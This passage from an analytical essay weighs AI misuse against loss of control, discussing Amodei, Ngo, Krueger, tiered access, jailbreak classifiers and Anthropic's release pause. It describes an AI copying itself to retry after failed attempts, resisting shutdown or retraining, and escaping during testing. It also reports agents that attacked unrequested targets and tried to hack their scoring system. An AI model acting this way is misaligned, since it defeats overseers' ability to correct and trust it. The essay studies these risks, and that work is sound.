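The largest omission is what happens after a failure. An outlier who fails will often die or go to prison, whereas an AI might keep copies of itself elsewhere, learn from the failure and try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an AI that gets 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for a person who gets one. If people had a 50% chance of shutting the AI down for good after each failure, its overall chance of success would fall to 18%. In this example, most of the extra danger comes from the AI's ability to resist correction.

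Defenders can also use nearly everyone else's AI against an outlier who misuses AI. If developers lose control of a widely used model, hospitals, power companies and governments may be relying on copies of the attacker. Defenders would benefit from the fact that a large model needs a lot of computing hardware and electricity, which are harder to hide than a person. Even so, a hostile AI that can spread and adapt looks considerably more dangerous than one more person with access to powerful AI.

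### Which danger comes first?

Sotos thinks misuse comes first almost by definition. A superintelligence has to excel in every field, including biotechnology, so software that excels in biotechnology must exist by the time a superintelligence does. He calls software that outperforms people in only one or a few fields a "savant". People with savants could do much of what he fears from a superintelligence, and do it earlier.

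AI hasn't developed quite as he expected. The models that might help a novice with biology are general-purpose systems that also write software, make plans and hack computers, so one model could plausibly bring both biological and autonomy risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei named biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" together as dangers that might come soon.

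A new model could also escape during internal testing, before the public can use it. Outsiders can't misuse its capabilities until the model is released or stolen, or a comparable open-weight model becomes available. For any given model, the opportunity for loss of control may therefore come before the opportunity for widespread misuse, which is the reverse of Sotos's order.

Small examples of both misuse and loss of control already exist. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes Amodei's account of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring their performance. Neither this incident nor the attacks people have planned with chatbots came close to ending humanity, so they don't show which danger will reach that scale first.

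If misuse becomes possible before loss of control, that would matter a lot only if enough people would misuse AI against their own self-interest. Suppose a million people gain the ability to devastate civilization five years before any AI can escape human control. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it per year, the risk over the five years is 0.5%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the risk is over 99%, and advanced civilization may not survive long enough to build an AI that can escape.

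Extinction may differ from devastation, because misuse might be able to cause extinction only once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous by itself. Misuse would then never be the only extinction risk from AI.

Biology is the most likely exception, since a weapon that spreads by itself doesn't require anyone to overpower governments. Amodei mentions "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that such organisms could be extremely dangerous, because existing life might be unable to break them down. Amodei writes that in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth. It is very uncertain whether anyone could make them and what they would do. Amodei also thinks an AI that could greatly speed up their creation would have to be far more capable than any that existed in January, so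 even this threat may involve an AI capable enough that people should worry about losing control of it.

But an AI able to escape control may never try. Whether misuse is as dangerous as loss of control therefore depends partly on how hard it is to give AI the goals its developers intend, which can't be learned from evidence about human motives. If it is fairly easy, most of the remaining danger will come from what people ask AI to do, but if it is very hard, preventing misuse won't be enough to keep people safe.

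### Where misuse and loss of control merge

Most misusers need an AI that obeys them, but the rare person who wants everyone dead needs much less obedience. They could remove an AI's safeguards, train it to be hostile and release it without caring whether they could control it afterward, so their misuse would lead to loss of control.

This person may be more dangerous than an outlier who has to supervise every step of an attack. But they would still need a model that could defeat the AI systems of companies and governments, which would probably have better models than the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists "deliberately engineered misalignment" as a separate danger and rates the risk as low, but that rating concerns the company's own models. Someone altering an open-weight model at home wouldn't face Anthropic's internal controls.

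Ngo suggests in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that people should stop separating misuse from misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one increasingly means telling it to carry out a task on its own, and its behaviour may look the same whether the idea came from a person or the AI. The technical work also overlaps, because developers have to monitor both users and models, and looking for a model that has secretly changed its behaviour resembles looking for a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that someone planted in it.

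He proposes talking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to take power illegitimately. It often wouldn't matter who was in charge in such a coalition. The idea fits a coup better than an outlier, who may want power only to destroy everything, or may not want it at all.

David Krueger, in the post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. This makes self-interest part of the problem. A developer who wants to live may still accept a 1% chance of killing everyone in order to get rich. That imposes the same risk on eight billion other people, for an expected 80 million deaths.

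Several people replying to Krueger defend the distinction. One separates cases where the people who turned on an AI wanted it to kill everyone from cases where they didn't, because newcomers often assume that any AI catastrophe must be deliberate. Another counts it as an accident when a would-be dictator builds an AI and fails to align it, since the dictator's intentions hardly matter if the AI won't carry them out.

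That test fails for the outlier who sets a hostile AI loose, because the AI's disobedience doesn't interfere with their plan. The distinction is still useful in most other cases, because self-interest can deter only a catastrophe that somebody intends or foresees.

### Would fewer holders be safer?

Narrowing access is the most direct answer to the problem of outliers. If few enough people have access to powerful AI, their ordinary wish to live becomes a real protection again.

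But it protects people only against destruction. Someone who wants to rule the world has a strong reason not to destroy it, and narrow access could give them an enormous advantage. Amodei considers misuse to seize power "likely substantially" more worrying than misuse by individuals and small groups to cause destruction. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one.

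He points out that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. AI could remove this check. His main fear about autonomous weapons in democracies is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

To guard against both outliers and coups, as few people as possible should be able to act alone, and many should have to agree before a coup could succeed. Suppose five officials must approve an attack on their own citizens, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is one in ten billion. A leader who picks the officials for their loyalty can raise that chance a great deal, and an AI that does all five jobs removes the need for their agreement. It would probably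 be safest to give a capability to a small number of institutions and require many people to approve each use.

Wider public access to AI offers limited protection against tyranny. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI can counter AI-driven repression, and a citizen with a chatbot account doesn't have a government's data centres, weapons or police. Spreading capability among several governments and companies would do more to stop any one of them from dominating the world, but Amodei warns that each could still be free to repress its own population.

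### Open release, tiered access and refusal

The case for open release is strongest when the likely attackers are states. Ngo argues that military programmes have probably produced most of the worst biological weapons, and that such programmes will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. Open models could then help defenders without giving the main attackers anything new. Open release also makes it harder for a company or government to keep the benefits of AI to itself.

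Publishing a model can give the rare misuser who isn't restrained by self-interest the knowledge and guidance they lack. In that case, the main objection to publishing is that it can't be undone. Whether to publish depends on whether more danger comes from governments that already have the capability or from individuals who don't.

Tiered access, in which trusted users get stronger models than the public, is a compromise that can be reversed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had launched two models from its strongest class. Anthropic then withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide following a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that they were back by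 July with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the order.

Nobody could have repaired an open-weight model that way. But if a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting through at least once. The company would have to notice the failed attempts and block the account.

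Tiered access also gives someone the power to decide who is trusted. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. This reduced the number of people who could check the model as well as the number who could misuse it. Monitoring users for signs of an attack has a similar drawback. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a scenario in which surveillance that is necessary against rogue actors expands beyond its original purpose through "mission creep".

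If an AI refuses to help with weapons, many people can use it every day without gaining the ability to make one. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, leaves most decisions to general principles but absolutely forbids help with producing biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Such refusals also hinder some honest users, since a scientist working on a treatment may ask some of the same questions as an attacker.

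An AI's refusal to obey might even protect against tyranny. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who would have disobeyed a terrible order, an AI that also disobeys such orders would restore some of the protection they provided.

Whoever trains the model decides what it refuses. A model can decline a task and remain under human control if it still lets its developers shut it down or retrain it. This kind of refusal works against customers and thieves with limited access, but not against the developers or a government that commands them, because they can retrain the model until it complies. To stop them, the model would have to resist retraining, and people would then have lost control of it. Limited refusals therefore ease the dilemma that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, but don't remove it.

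### Anthropic's pause

In November, Anthropic took separate steps against misuse and loss of control. Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in Johnson). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and the security of their parameters. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

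The release pause limits how many people hold a model, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping before release. Alex Amadori, of the advocacy organisation ControlAI, made this objection to an essay Amodei published in June, arguing that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its deployment. Anthropic's limits on internal use and its training delay partly meet the objection. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Better security for a model's parameters helps with both misuse and loss of control, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

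Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. He thinks a halt is infeasible, would give up great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

One company's pause reduces how many people have a powerful model only while nobody else offers a similar one with weaker safeguards. Meanwhile, Anthropic keeps its strongest models, and it belongs to one of the groups that Amodei worries could misuse AI to gain power. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could help prevent a seizure of power only if they could detect it in time and report it to someone able to stop it.
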